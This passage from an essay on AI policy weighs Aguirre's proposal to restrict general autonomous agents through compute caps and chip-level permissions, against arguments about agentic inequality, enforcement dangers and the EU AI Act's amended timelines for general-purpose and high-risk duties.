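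These figures fit the theory, but mergers or cheaper transport could also have helped the big chains. The figures mostly measure market share, and a chain can grow while giving its managers more freedom. The chapter gives only one example of a modern AI agent running a business, an Anthropic experiment in which a language model managed a small shop. The model made some absurd choices and failed to make a profit. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that past trends may not predict the effects of more powerful AI.

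They also give reasons why some decisions might stay local. People may keep an advantage in rare situations that provide little data, and the law may require a human to decide. A distant computer may also respond too slowly, as when a drone's signal is jammed. They expect these exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves.

### If everyone had an agent

A ban on general agents would also take them away from people with little power. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Inequality*, suggest that agents could help poorer people claim the benefits they are entitled to, compare prices and negotiate with companies. A start-up could do work that once needed a large staff, and a small campaign group could draft its own policy proposals. Sharp and colleagues discuss "universal basic agency", in which every citizen would be entitled to some AI assistance.

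Access alone would not make people equal, because agents also differ in quality and number. A tenant with one basic agent may still lose a dispute to a landlord with thousands of better ones. Sharp and colleagues cite studies in which a stronger corporate agent consistently out-negotiated a weaker consumer agent. Large firms can also use their data to improve their agents, attract more customers and so collect more data.

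Some of people's influence comes from being needed, and an agent can't replace that either. It can file a citizen's appeal against a tax bill, but a government whose own agents run the tax office can reject the appeal without anyone's cooperation. Wide access to agents would help citizens most in a country where courts and elections still restrain the government.

Aguirre's plan would still let ordinary people use a general, autonomous assistant, as long as its ability stays well below expert level. The same cap on ability would apply to rich users, which would narrow the gap in quality between their assistants and everyone else's. But the speed limit applies to each connected system, so a large company could still run far more separate assistants than a household.

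### Enforcement and its dangers

Aguirre would enforce the computing limits through chips, because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. Large groups of AI chips would need regular permission to keep working, and a model would stop if the permission didn't arrive. Whoever granted that permission would have great power. Aguirre concedes that within a country the system would look a lot like nationalising computing. But he says regulators would need to know only how much computing a customer used, without seeing the data or the model, and that chips could require signatures from several independent bodies.

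Shared control would make it harder for one official to shut down a critic's AI, but only if the bodies sharing it were truly independent. A government that controlled them all could switch off its opponents' systems and exempt its own army, giving it the kind of exclusive access to AI that makes a coup easier.

Licensing could also favour established companies. An audit that cost $5 million would take half the revenue of a start-up earning $10 million a year, but only 0.1% of the revenue of a company earning $5 billion. Sharp and colleagues add that heavy requirements might lead developers to abandon smaller countries. Aguirre's lighter rules for narrow and weak systems would reduce the burden on many start-ups. But he would also support *A Narrow Path*, a rival plan that would put all of the most advanced AI development under a single international body, leaving even fewer organisations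 in charge of it.

Other countries might not comply. Aguirre would have the United States ask companies to pause training above the limit, and it could lift the pause if other countries refused to follow. The countries that make advanced chips would then negotiate a treaty, create an inspection agency and restrict chip sales to anyone who stayed out. He thinks governments would join out of self-interest, because AGI would take power from whoever built it. He points out that armies have chosen not to create cloned soldiers, although nobody stopped them.

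This reply fits badly with the argument about cooperation. A ruler has little reason to want agents that disobey, but obedient agents could replace soldiers and civil servants. A government that believed it could keep its agents loyal would have a strong motive to cheat. Aguirre admits that attempts to stop major powers from developing technologies they badly want have a poor record. The treaty would then depend on inspectors finding the chips, which would become harder as better hardware and software reduced the number needed.

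Customers might also build forbidden agents out of permitted models, since a short program can turn a capable language model into an agent. Aguirre acknowledges that it may be hard to build a very general and capable model that people can't easily make autonomous. He partly addresses this by counting a system as autonomous if it could easily be made so. But he rated o3 as strong in intelligence in early 2025, and customers can easily use newer general-purpose models as agents. Many products on sale in 2026 would therefore probably need a guarantee that nobody can give, and governments would have to withdraw them.

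Developers could try to keep a general model passive by limiting its ability to plan or by training it to avoid questions about what to do. A supplier that keeps its model closed can also watch for customers who use it to build agents. Aguirre proposes that regulators assume users of an open model will remove its safeguards. The most capable general models would then have to stay closed, which would make customers more dependent on a few suppliers.

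Aguirre doubts that open models would disperse power much, because Microsoft, Apple and Google still dominate operating systems despite free alternatives. He would rather have public bodies and non-profits develop AI. But open models can give a customer an alternative when a supplier threatens to withdraw, as they did for Cursor. Public AI would have to be good enough to serve the same purpose.

### What European law encourages

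Existing law pushes companies towards tools much less strongly. The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models and for systems with high-risk uses. The EU amended the Act in July 2026. National Law Review reports that the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, due to begin in August 2026, will now apply from 2 December 2027. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, those for AI built into regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028. The amendment did not suspend the duties for general-purpose models, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says it expanded the enforcement role of the AI Office, the EU body that supervises those models.

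| | General-purpose models | High-risk uses |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duties | The range of tasks the model can do | What people use the system for, such as hiring or law enforcement |
| When they apply | Already in force | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| What a narrow model changes | Its developer avoids the duties | Nothing, if the use is the same |

The delay to the Act's high-risk rules slightly favours narrow models for now. A company that develops a narrow model to rank job applicants has until December 2027 to comply with those rules, while developers of general-purpose models already have duties under the Act. But choosing a narrow system to rank applicants does not exempt an employer from the high-risk rules, because they depend on how the system is used. The Act therefore does little to change buyers' preference for general-purpose models.

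The high-risk rules do more to discourage autonomy, because they require developers to design systems that people can oversee. A bank saves less by replacing its staff with an agent if it has to keep someone able to intervene in credit decisions. The delay postpones that incentive. Even when the rules take effect, a company will be free to use a highly autonomous agent for work the Act does not class as high-risk.

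Rules based on use suit facial recognition better than Aguirre's categories do. He would require nothing before a developer trained such a narrow system, and possibly a safety case before its release. The Act lists biometrics and law enforcement among its high-risk fields. But Aguirre objects that the Act does not forbid the development of AGI, is hard to enforce against American companies and exempts military AI. The military exemption matters most for the argument about cooperation, because an army that replaced its soldiers with AI agents would remove some of the people best able to stop a coup.
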